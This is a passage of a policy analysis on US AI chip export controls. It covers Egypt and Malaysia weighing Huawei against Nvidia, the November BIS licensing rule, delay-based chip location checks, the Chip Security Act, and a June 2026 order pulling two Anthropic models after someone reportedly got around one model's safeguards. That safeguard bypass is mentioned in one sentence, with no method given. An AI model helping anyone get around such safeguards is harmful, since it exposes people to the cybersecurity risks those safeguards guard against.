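Adeli describes American policy in 2026 as "negotiated inclusion", in which access to advanced chips depends on bilateral bargains, and takes the UAE as the clearest model. Egypt has much less to bargain with. The UAE could finance its own data centres and invest in American ones. The Belfer Center describes an Egyptian economy built on capital-intensive state projects that increasingly rely on foreign money, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that the region's wars have cost the Suez Canal more than 60 percent of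 its revenue. Egypt can offer a large market and the submarine cables between Europe and Asia that cross its territory, but it probably needs someone else to pay for much of the hardware.

The cost of borrowing could matter to Egypt as much as the conditions on the chips. If Huawei offered a cheap Chinese loan and the Americans offered only a licence application, Egypt might choose Huawei even if it had no objection to the American conditions. An outside observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the conditions had driven Egypt away.

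A buyer in Egypt's position can expect more attention from the United States once a Chinese company has made an offer, as Malaysia also found. But that attention may not produce a data centre. Bloomberg noted that an American project in Kenya, which the Biden administration had promoted as a model for its AI diplomacy in Africa, had stalled. A private project such as Cassava's may arrive sooner than anything the State Department arranges, though it too depends on a licence that the US government can delay or change.

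Huawei offers a more complete package for a government that wants a working security system. According to a person familiar with its approach, Huawei's strategy largely follows Beijing's relations with each country, so a friendly government might get chips that a better-paying customer would not. The 2,008 chips for Egypt would be only about 0.2 percent of the million Huawei would make in 2026 under McGuire's middle scenario. Yet within weeks of the bid, Huawei had reportedly paused its global sales plans because of demand at home. It may have made an exception for Egypt, but Egyptian officials judging the bid would have had to consider whether the chips would arrive within 12 months.

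They would also have had to consider American law. Bloomberg could not establish whether American officials had repeated their warnings about Ascend chips in the talks with Cairo. The 2025 guidance names the 910B, which Huawei proposed as an option for the inference clusters, but not the 950. BIS could still apply the same reasoning to the 950 if it found that American technology had gone into it. Egypt's armed forces depend on American military aid, so that risk could matter more to them than a fine.

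## Malaysia: two national AI systems and a halt in American shipments

Malaysia, unlike Egypt, seems to be accepting help from both sides. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a national AI system. By December, after a phone call from the US secretary of state and an offer of $50 million, it was preparing two systems, one with Chinese technology and one with American. Between those dates, a new US rule required licences for most advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, and Nvidia halted server shipments there.

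### The announcement of May 2025

Malaysia's first public plan for Ascend chips lasted a few days. The deputy minister announced it in a speech in May 2025, and the speech's remarks about Huawei were then retracted. According to Lim, the speech also promised to adapt language models such as DeepSeek's for local use, and Malaysia expected to be the first country in the region with a full-stack sovereign AI system.

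BIS had issued its guidance on Ascend chips only the week before. Malaysian officials may have dropped a real plan under pressure, or the speech may have described a deal before any contract existed. In either case, Malaysia lost little by the retraction because it had no Ascend chips to give up.

### Leaning towards Huawei

The idea came up again in September 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware as the backbone of a 2 billion ringgit (nearly $500 million) project to give the country more control over its data (*Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The chip was the Ascend 910C, one of the chips BIS had named in its guidance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.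 Malaysia had signed nothing, and it was unclear how many chips it would buy.

American licence conditions don't explain Malaysia's interest well. Malaysia was not on the older control lists and BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so in September a Malaysian ministry could have bought Nvidia chips without a licence. The burden of the conditions, $C$ in the earlier comparison, was therefore close to zero for the ministry.

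Price doesn't easily explain it either. China Mobile's recent orders work out at about $24,000 per Ascend card. If Malaysia spent half its budget on chips, it could buy roughly 10,000 Ascend cards at that price, or about as many of Nvidia's H100s at $25,000 each. If a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek researchers estimate, the Nvidia chips would do about 1.6 times as much work. Huawei may have offered a large discount, or a more complete package of software and support. Malaysian officials may also have worried that Washington would change the rules, which it did about ten weeks after the report.

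Huawei could probably make 10,000 chips for Malaysia, which would be 2 percent of the 910Cs in McGuire's middle scenario for 2026. It was less certain to deliver them, because Liang had reported in August that the chip was sold out in China.

### Rubio's request

In late October Secretary of State Marco Rubio phoned Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and said that Washington wanted American companies to take part in the project, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Malaysia had given 5G work to the Swedish company Ericsson and later let Huawei in too. Rubio argued that if Malaysia could make room for a Chinese company in its 5G network, it could make room for American companies in AI. A Chinese summary of the report, ifeng's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* ("Malaysia Plans Two Sovereign AI Systems", 2026), gives further details of the call.

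Rubio used Huawei's presence as a precedent even though American officials have spent years urging governments to keep the company out of 5G. He was asking for a share of the project, whereas G42 had to remove all its Huawei hardware. This may be partly because G42 wanted to host American companies and their models, while Malaysia's system was meant for its own government's data. American officials may also have judged that a demand to exclude Huawei would fail.

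Rubio proposed a group of American companies led by IBM and including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Ifeng reports that Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request but planned to accept it because Washington offered $50 million towards the second system. US limits on chip exports would not affect that system. The offer was public by 19 November, when bangkokbiznews' *สหรัฐร่วมพัฒนา 'AI Cloud แห่งชาติ'* ("US Co-develops 'National AI Cloud'", 2026) reported it alongside Malaysia's own 2 billion ringgit.

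The American money is about a tenth of Malaysia's budget. If the IBM group spent all of it on H100s, it could buy about 2,000. Those chips could run many government services, but the money seems a small payment for redesigning a national project. Malaysia may have had larger reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, especially its commercial data centres.

These events are better evidence of leverage than anything that happened in Egypt. Washington offered money after learning of Malaysia's interest in Huawei, and Malaysia apparently accepted. But Malaysian officials were reportedly displeased, which suggests that they had not been using Huawei mainly to attract an American offer.

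### Which data goes where

Malaysia originally planned one platform for all government data, including classified material. Its officials now have to decide how two systems will work together and which data each will hold. This is harder than running two phone networks, which follow common standards that let their customers call each other. An AI system can answer a question about tax records only if it has access to those records.

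Malaysia could divide its data by sensitivity, with classified files on one system and ordinary records on the other. It would then have to decide which foreign supplier to trust with the classified files. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities, with a warrant or other legal order, demand data that American cloud companies control, even if it is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. Both laws matter more if the supplier operates the machines, because a company that only sells a server has far less access to it.

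Officials could instead divide the work by ministry, which would be simpler to administer but make it harder to combine records. Or they could copy the most important data to both systems. That would protect services if either supplier withdrew, but both suppliers' equipment would then handle data that the project was supposed to bring under national control.

### The much larger commercial business

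Malaysia's commercial data centres use far more computing power than the government project would. A single 100-megawatt data centre, not unusually large today, could hold about 32,000 Nvidia processors at the 3.1 kilowatts per processor in Humain's plan. Even at the H100's price, those processors would cost about $800 million, well above the national project's entire budget.

These data centres run on American chips, and their tenants include Chinese companies that could not buy the chips themselves. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes this as a loophole that Washington wanted to close, in a region where the industry is booming. Many of these data centres are in Malaysia, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest's *มาเลเซียย้ำรักษาสมดุลสัมพันธ์จีน-สหรัฐฯ* ("Malaysia Stresses Balance in China-US Relations", 2026).

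This gives Washington leverage over Malaysia that has little to do with the government's own chips. A ministry might be content with Ascend chips, but its choice could affect how American officials treat licence applications from companies that need tens of thousands of Nvidia processors. Nobody has reported that Rubio threatened to link the two, but Anwar could have seen the risk without a threat. So the American offer's value to Malaysia probably depended more on the country's commercial industry than on the national system.

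### What the November rule requires

The two licence requirements in BIS's November rule apply independently. One covers chips going to Malaysia and the four other listed countries. The other applies worldwide if the data centre serves customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China.

The worldwide requirement's threshold of 12 million units equals about 333 of Nvidia's B200s, which would draw roughly one megawatt at Humain's rate. A 100-megawatt data centre could therefore cross the threshold by renting 1 percent of its capacity to a Chinese company. These examples follow the text from BIS and the account by Morrison Foerster:

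| Situation | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 100 B200s for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five listed countries |
| An American cloud company imports 10,000 B200s into Malaysia for European customers | No | American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment |
| The American company buys 400 more to rent to a Chinese AI laboratory | Yes | The laboratory would get 14.4 million units |
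| A German company buys 300 for its data centre in Germany to rent to the laboratory | No | The laboratory would get 10.8 million units |
| The German company does the same at two linked sites | Yes | BIS adds the sites together |
| A Chinese retailer rents 400 in Germany to choose which products to show customers | No | BIS exempts commercial recommender systems |

BIS treats sites as linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as one network. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that operators with several buildings consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also thinks companies should comment on the threshold and on how sites are added together. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

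The licence requirement also applies to a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after it has received its chips. The owner or operator must get the licence, even if someone else imported the hardware. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case.

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories all have to check who their customers are, including who indirectly owns or controls them. For example, a start-up registered in Kuala Lumpur counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The worldwide requirement applies only if a party has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but BIS's regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask.

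The rule also makes it harder for companies in the listed countries to design their own AI chips. Chip factories must presume that many advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless shown otherwise, and BIS has left designers in those countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Washington would therefore have more control over whether a Malaysian company could have its design made at a foreign factory such as TSMC's. This made Malaysia's alternatives to American chips, which might have included its own as well as Huawei's, a little worse.

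### The American case for the rule

A Chinese laboratory can train the same model on chips it rents in Malaysia as on chips it owns in Shanghai. The United States already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere, so BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS fears that Chinese companies could use the computing power to build models that help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. It also judged that the five listed countries presented an unacceptable risk of diversion, in which chips go to users or places that the licence rules forbid.

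The threshold makes some sense for training. Running at 35 percent of their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, chips worth 12 million units would take about six years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's cutoff for the most advanced models. Ten thousand B200s would take about ten weeks. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent small clusters freely but requires a licence for clusters large enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

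It is a weaker barrier to inference. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s at each of several unlinked sites and serve different users from each one. Training a single model across those sites would be much slower, because the chips need to exchange results constantly. So BIS may be better able to limit the training of new Chinese models than their use.

The rule is also narrower than a ban, because it exempts small amounts of rented computing power and lets BIS approve larger ones. An operator that rents only to Malaysian hospitals and European banks should in principle be able to get chips once it has a licence. It might even prefer this rule if the alternative were a congressional ban on all sales to the region.

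But the licence requirement for Malaysia applies to that operator too, even if it has no Chinese customers. BIS could have relied on the worldwide requirement alone, which targets Chinese use directly. It presumably added the five countries because a local company might lie about its customers or resell the chips. American officials can more easily investigate and punish a company headquartered in the United States, which helps explain the exemption for such companies. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

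### Nvidia stops shipping

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) lists the same four countries but not Brazil, the fifth on BIS's list.

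BIS had not ordered a complete halt, since American-headquartered companies in those countries were still exempt and other buyers could apply for licences. But Nvidia had reason to be cautious. It had only three days between BIS filing the rule for public inspection and the rule taking effect, and many servers reach the buyer through several companies, any of which might have a hidden Chinese owner. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to diverted chips and predictions of close scrutiny by Congress. Delaying a few orders would harm Nvidia much less than an accusation that it had supplied a smuggler, especially since it could probably sell the same servers elsewhere.

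The buyer bears more of the cost of this caution. An operator that had planned to rent out 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each would lose about $1.4 million in revenue for each month of delay, while still paying for the building and staff. It might also lose customers it had promised a start date.

Governments in the region responded mildly to the rule. InfoQuest reported on 24 November that Malaysia wanted to balance its relations with China and the United States and insisted that Beijing did not interfere in its technology agreements. Two days later The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) described Malaysia as determined to stay neutral. Singapore was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). None of these governments is known to have responded by announcing a purchase from Huawei, though two or three weeks is a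 short time to change suppliers.

In Thailand, the concern was partly about competition from American companies. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that data-centre costs could rise and that the exemption could favour American cloud firms. A Thai bank that does not want to wait for a local operator's Nvidia chips can rent the same kind of chip from Amazon or Microsoft. The bank would still use American technology, but the Thai operator would lose a customer.

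### Whether two systems are a hedge

Malaysian officials had designed a single system and added the second at Washington's request. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Malaysia's first choice was a platform built mainly on Huawei hardware, and it accepted an American system because refusing seemed worse. Its plan is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate hedging, or buying from both sides to avoid depending on either, than two contracts it had sought on its own would be.

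The second system could still be worth having. Let $p_a$ be the chance that Malaysia loses the Chinese system, through missing parts, poor support or American penalties, and $p_g$ the chance that it loses the American one. Let $L$ be the damage from a complete loss of service and $D$ the extra cost of the second system. If each system could take over all the work of the other, and the two risks were independent, adding the American system would pay when

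$$p_a(1-p_g)L > D.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 20 percent for the Chinese system and 10 percent for the American one, and that a complete loss of service would cost $300 million. The left side is then $54 million. A second system priced at $100 million would not be worth buying, but it would be if Washington paid $50 million. A fairly small grant can change the decision of a government that already sees some value in a second supplier.

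Neither assumption is safe. The risks are linked because a crisis between the United States and China could interrupt support for both systems at once. And if officials had divided the data between the two systems, neither could take over from the other. With the same chances of 20 and 10 percent, a divided system would have a 28 percent chance of losing at least one half, compared with a 20 percent chance of losing the single Chinese system. Each loss would affect fewer services, but losses would be more frequent.

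How Malaysia divides its data between the two systems will determine what sort of hedge it gets. If both systems hold copies of the important records and can run the same models, Malaysia could drop either supplier and would negotiate from a stronger position later. If each holds different records, Malaysia will depend on both suppliers, and either could disrupt part of the government.

Either arrangement is only a partial success for rules built on chip exports. Washington can attach conditions to the American system but not to the Huawei one, so officials could use the Huawei system for whatever the conditions forbid. But the commercial data centres, which have most of the computing power, would remain under American rules. A modest Ascend system in a government building matters much less if the main aim is to keep track of very large clusters than if it is to keep Huawei out of Malaysia.

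### The cost of an unreliable supplier

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position quickly during 2026. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) said bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop their existing activities if they were otherwise following the rules. Less than six months later, it gave operators with large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so a company could worry about past business as well as future orders.

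These events should raise most buyers' estimates of $K$, which in the earlier comparison is the expected loss from a cut-off or a change in terms. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now knows that Washington can add its country to a list at three days' notice, and that Nvidia may stop deliveries even where the law allows them. BIS can add more countries, so operators in Vietnam or the Philippines might sensibly raise their estimates too. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so even a company in regular contact with BIS might have had little warning.

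A higher $K$ makes American chips less attractive, but buyers switch only if the alternative is better. Huawei had reportedly shelved its global sales plans in September because it could not meet demand at home, so it was not a reliable supplier either. Many commercial tenants also want Nvidia's software. A Malaysian operator whose shipment is late would probably wait, sell the business to an American company or delay building rather than fill its data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips.

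The rule may even make Ascend chips harder for foreign buyers to get. Some Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia will turn to Huawei instead. Unless Huawei increases production enough to meet this extra demand, it will have fewer chips to export to Malaysia.

The effect could be different for projects that start in 2028 or 2029. A government planning a data centre that far ahead can train engineers on Huawei's software, avoid programs that run only on Nvidia chips and ask for a design that accepts either company's chips. These preparations would cost much less than buying Ascend chips now and would make it easier to switch once Huawei had enough to sell. They would not show up in sales figures for 2026, because the government might keep buying Nvidia chips until it switched.

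## Location checks on chips and the fear of a remote shut-off

A change in American licensing rules can stop a buyer's next shipment, but chips already in the buyer's data centre keep running. Some foreign officials worry that Washington could one day switch those off too. In December 2026 Congress was close to requiring companies to track exported AI chips, and critics often treat such tracking as a step towards a "kill switch" that could disable technology remotely. The checks under discussion would show where a chip is without shutting it off. The fear has grown anyway, mainly because the US government briefly cut foreigners off from two leading AI models in June 2026.

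### How a delay becomes a distance

The usual design needs a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature, so it knows which chip answered, and records how long the exchange took. If the reply takes time $t$ to return and the signal travels at speed $c$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server can be at most

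$$d \leq \frac{c \cdot t}{2}.$$

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. In optical fibre the signal moves at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two thirds of the speed of light in empty space.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds from a chip in Kuala Lumpur. The chip can be no more than

$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 0.008}{2} = 800 \text{ kilometres}$$

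away. The real distance is a little over 300 kilometres. The limit is loose because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its answer. All of this makes the chip look further away than it is. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the reply rules out China comfortably. It would do so even if the signal had somehow travelled at its full speed in empty space, which would raise the limit to 1,200 kilometres.

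The same reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because a circle of 800 kilometres around Singapore also takes in much of Sumatra and the southern end of Thailand. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius, so a closer server can narrow the area. A reply within 1 millisecond to a server in Kuala Lumpur would place the chip within 100 kilometres of that city. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that an operator can also combine replies to several servers, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap. Past records of delays can narrow the area further, but the result is then a statistical estimate rather than a firm limit.

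*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's precision as relatively low. The method is still precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, and a buyer might prefer this to revealing an exact address. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the imprecision gives some privacy protection. It also describes a version in which the chip itself measures the delay and reports only that it is in a permitted location.

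### How checks compare for the buyer

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated ten ways of checking compliance that could be ready within about a year. These five show the range:

| Check | What it covers | Effectiveness | Access to the buyer's site or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | Where the chip is | High | Not invasive |
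| On-site inspection | Where the chip is | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Where the chip is | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Stricter customer checks before a sale | Who is buying | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of the computing power a cloud company supplies | What the chip is used for | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, and nobody yet uses delay-based checks to enforce export controls. Still, the ratings suggest that a buyer who objects to American inspectors has a reason to welcome automatic checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose measuring delays all the time and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. BIS could not send people to every data centre, because it has a small budget and outdated technology.

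### Locating, limiting and disabling

A location check shows the seller or its government roughly where a chip is. If the result is missing or unexpected, someone has to ask the owner about it, and the chip keeps running in the meantime.

A limit on use changes what the chip will do. For example, it might prevent the chip from joining a cluster above a certain size or from working outside an approved area (geofencing). Remote disabling goes further, because it would let someone else turn off a chip that its owner was using lawfully and within the approved area.

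Critics merge location checks with geofencing partly because geofencing needs a location check. A government that installs the check has one part of a geofence, though it would still have to add a way to stop the chip. A buyer can therefore believe what Washington says about the present design and still worry about what a later law might require. In the earlier comparison, a location check alone adds very little to $C$, the cost of the conditions, but a credible risk of remote disabling could add a great deal to $K$, the expected loss from a cut-off.

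If a ministry owned 10,000 American chips and 5 percent of them failed each year, it would still have about 8,600 working chips three years after Washington banned all further sales and spare parts. If Washington instead disabled the chips remotely, the ministry would have no working chips on the first day.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead it in the House, and Republican Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Cotton's original version would have required location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

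Later versions are milder. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. Exporters would then have to secure data-centre AI chips going abroad with a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them to China or another country of concern. The Commerce Secretary could accept:

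- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- delay-based checks through a trusted server, using software or firmware (the basic software built into a device);
- other methods that give significant confidence that the chips are where they should be.

A location signal is only one option, and the Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Malaysia could probably just certify that it still controls its chips. A Malaysian competitor would be more likely to need location signals or audits, which would add to the advantage American companies already have under the November licensing rule.

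The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) describes some drafts of the Act as including a remote kill switch. But Huizenga's June text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware.

The Act would not create a kill switch, but it does not forbid one either, so it gives buyers no permanent assurance against one. It leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact and orders yearly studies of stronger measures, starting within two years. Those studies must cover ways of preventing "unauthorized use", which sounds more like limiting what chips can do than locating them. The Secretary could later make some of these measures compulsory, although the text gives priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

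One provision of Huizenga's text addresses the danger of losing buyers. It would require the Secretary to assess each year how competitive foreign AI chips are. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements after finding that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export-control powers had not dealt with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that lack such checks. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Huawei's exports are still so small that a Secretary would struggle to justify a waiver soon.

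### The Act in the annual defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026. By July, Senate leaders planned to include it and two other chip bills in their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills' supporters needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

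Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported for Reuters that the text of the combined bill came out on 8 December. It would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that same week. The Act was not yet law, but it was closer than it had ever been. If the final version keeps Huizenga's timetable, Commerce would have until late 2027 to impose the checks, even if the president signs the bill in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the deadlines are upper limits and urges the department to move much faster.

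The bill would also bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to McGuire, quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. BIS already requires such licences under its November rule, so the bill's licence requirement would mainly make it harder for a later administration to drop them.

### What Nvidia says

In its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia said that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It was responding both to proposals in Washington and to Chinese officials, who had just summoned the company over its H20 chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia called built-in controls a "gift to hackers" and urged American policymakers to abandon them.

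Nvidia distinguishes between controls fixed in hardware and software that the owner chooses to run. A phone's owner can turn its "find my phone" feature on or off, and the maker can repair flaws in the software. Flaws in a chip are hard to repair after it leaves the factory. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) notes that Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, as a warning.

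Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that uses signal delays to check a chip's location, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and customers would choose whether to install it. But BIS could make installation a licence condition. Customers would still be technically able to remove the software, but doing so would break the terms on which they got the chips.

Nvidia's public and private positions may also differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing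 and did not respond to requests for comment. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster has reason to present it as practical. Still, the arithmetic is simple and Avellar and Grunewald describe a prototype on Nvidia's H100, so feasibility is probably not the main obstacle. Nvidia has more reason to worry about how foreign customers would react.

### Whether light checks could widen sales

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that supporters of the Act expect some customers to gain from it, because exporters could sell sensitive chips to countries like Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would be passed on to China. It also describes a letter from companies that back the Act and reject the claim that it would hurt American sales.

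The reasoning is sound, within limits. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, expects five applicants to pass their chips on to China, and will tolerate no more than two undetected cases. If it can't tell which five are dishonest, it may refuse or delay all 100. A location check that exposed four of the five would leave one undetected case, and BIS could approve all 100. The 95 honest buyers would gain much more from getting their chips than they would lose by having those chips answer a server's signals.

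A location check would show only where a chip is. If a Chinese laboratory rents a processor in Johor over the internet, the processor is still where its licence allows it to be. Location checks therefore help with diversion but not with remote use, which the November rule also targets. They would be most useful to a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers, because one with large Chinese tenants would still have to show BIS who was using its machines.

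Huizenga's text doesn't guarantee easier approval even for the first of these operators. It calls for any recommendations the Commerce Department has on letting chips with security mechanisms go to more countries, and the department could recommend nothing. If BIS adds the checks and keeps the licence requirement, the buyer has to meet another condition without getting any benefit.

No buyer has yet had to accept a location check, so it is unsurprising that none is known to have refused American chips over one. G42's decision to let American officials see who uses its data centres suggests that a large buyer would accept much more than a location signal every few hours. A ministry that keeps police or military records on its machines might object even to the signal, or it might accept a chip that reports only that it is still in the country.

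### The June cut-off and Rubio's cable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared serious cybersecurity risks after someone reportedly got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable. It could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to comply, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the order later that month. Chavez (2026) writes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the order was the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

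The order named no hostile country and covered allies as well as rivals. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said it showed that "the US holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Executives in Asia used the disruption to promote their own products. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order damaged the administration's campaign to export American AI.

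On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with answers to such complaints. Reuters reviewed the cable, and The Jerusalem Post carried its report. Rubio told the diplomats to say that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or asking for 30 days of testing before a release, is not a kill switch. "There is no government 'magic button'," he wrote. He also wrote that American companies could build independent infrastructure for foreign customers: "They build it. It's yours." He told the diplomats to present American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money.

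Rubio's claim is largely right for chips. Anthropic ran its models on computers it controlled, and customers reached them over the internet, so one decision in the United States ended the service everywhere. An Nvidia chip in Cairo, by contrast, can run without the company's permission. A government that owns its chips and runs an open-weight model on them is much less exposed to a shut-off than one that rents both, though it still depends on American companies for repairs, software updates and the next generation of hardware.

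Few officials in Europe seem likely to find that comforting, because a technical explanation of what one chip can do does little to reassure a buyer who distrusts the US government in general. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that he sympathised with the safety reasons for the order, but thought an administration that uses tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies would have trouble selling its message. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, pointed to American threats against Denmark.

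Rubio's cable also continued an earlier campaign. In February the administration had ordered diplomats to lobby against foreign attempts to regulate how American technology companies handle data, according to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). When the same officials later promised "it's yours," a government that wanted control over its data might reasonably have asked for that promise in writing.

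### What Europe has done about it

In June 2026, the European Commission proposed new rules for public purchases of cloud and AI services. Henna Virkkunen, who presented them, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require control of the full supply chain, free of interference by non-EU countries. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and in some cases replace foreign services with European ones.

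Chavez thinks the proposal conflates two American powers. Washington can cut off a service through sanctions or export controls, and it can make an American company hand over data under laws such as the CLOUD Act. European ownership helps protect data as long as no American company can access it, but ownership helps less against a cut-off because a European-owned cloud may still depend on American chips, software and updates.

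A cut-off can happen without a hidden switch. After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected that statement, after reports that the company had warned the court it would lose the service entirely unless it disconnected him.

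American cloud companies have responded by redesigning what they sell. Amazon has set up a European cloud run by EU residents, and Google offers systems with no connection to outside networks. Microsoft has promised to fight orders to suspend its European operations and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. None of these measures would override a sanctions order, as Chavez points out, but they could slow a cut-off and keep some services running during it.

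European governments also sought more access to the technology they feared losing. The Next Web reports that EU finance ministers pressed for guaranteed use of Anthropic's systems and that Austria suggested hosting the company in Europe. This looks more like hedging against Washington than rejecting American technology, and none of it involves buying from China. A cloud running on Huawei's chips would presumably fail the highest European level too, since it would depend on another foreign government. Chavez warns that some allies will eventually turn to Chinese AI, but he does not name any that have.

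He proposes that Washington commit to cutting off a trusted partner only for stated reasons, such as diverting technology or a serious security breach. Except in an emergency, it would give notice and time to fix the problem, and it would keep essential services such as health care running. He suggests writing these terms into deals under the American AI Exports Program and later into law. Such a commitment would lower $K$ more than anything in Rubio's cable, although the buyer would still have to trust a government that had changed its chip rules repeatedly in two years.

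### Whether stated trust predicts purchases

The best-known survey of opinion in Southeast Asia, where both the United States and China sell chips, is the yearly poll by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. For *The State of Southeast Asia: 2025 Survey Report*, the institute questioned about 2,000 people in government, business, research, the media and civil society across eleven countries in early 2025. About 47 percent were confident that the United States would "do the right thing" in world affairs, and about 37 percent were confident that China would. If Southeast Asia had to align with one of the two, 52 percent said it should choose the United States. A year earlier, a bare majority had picked China.

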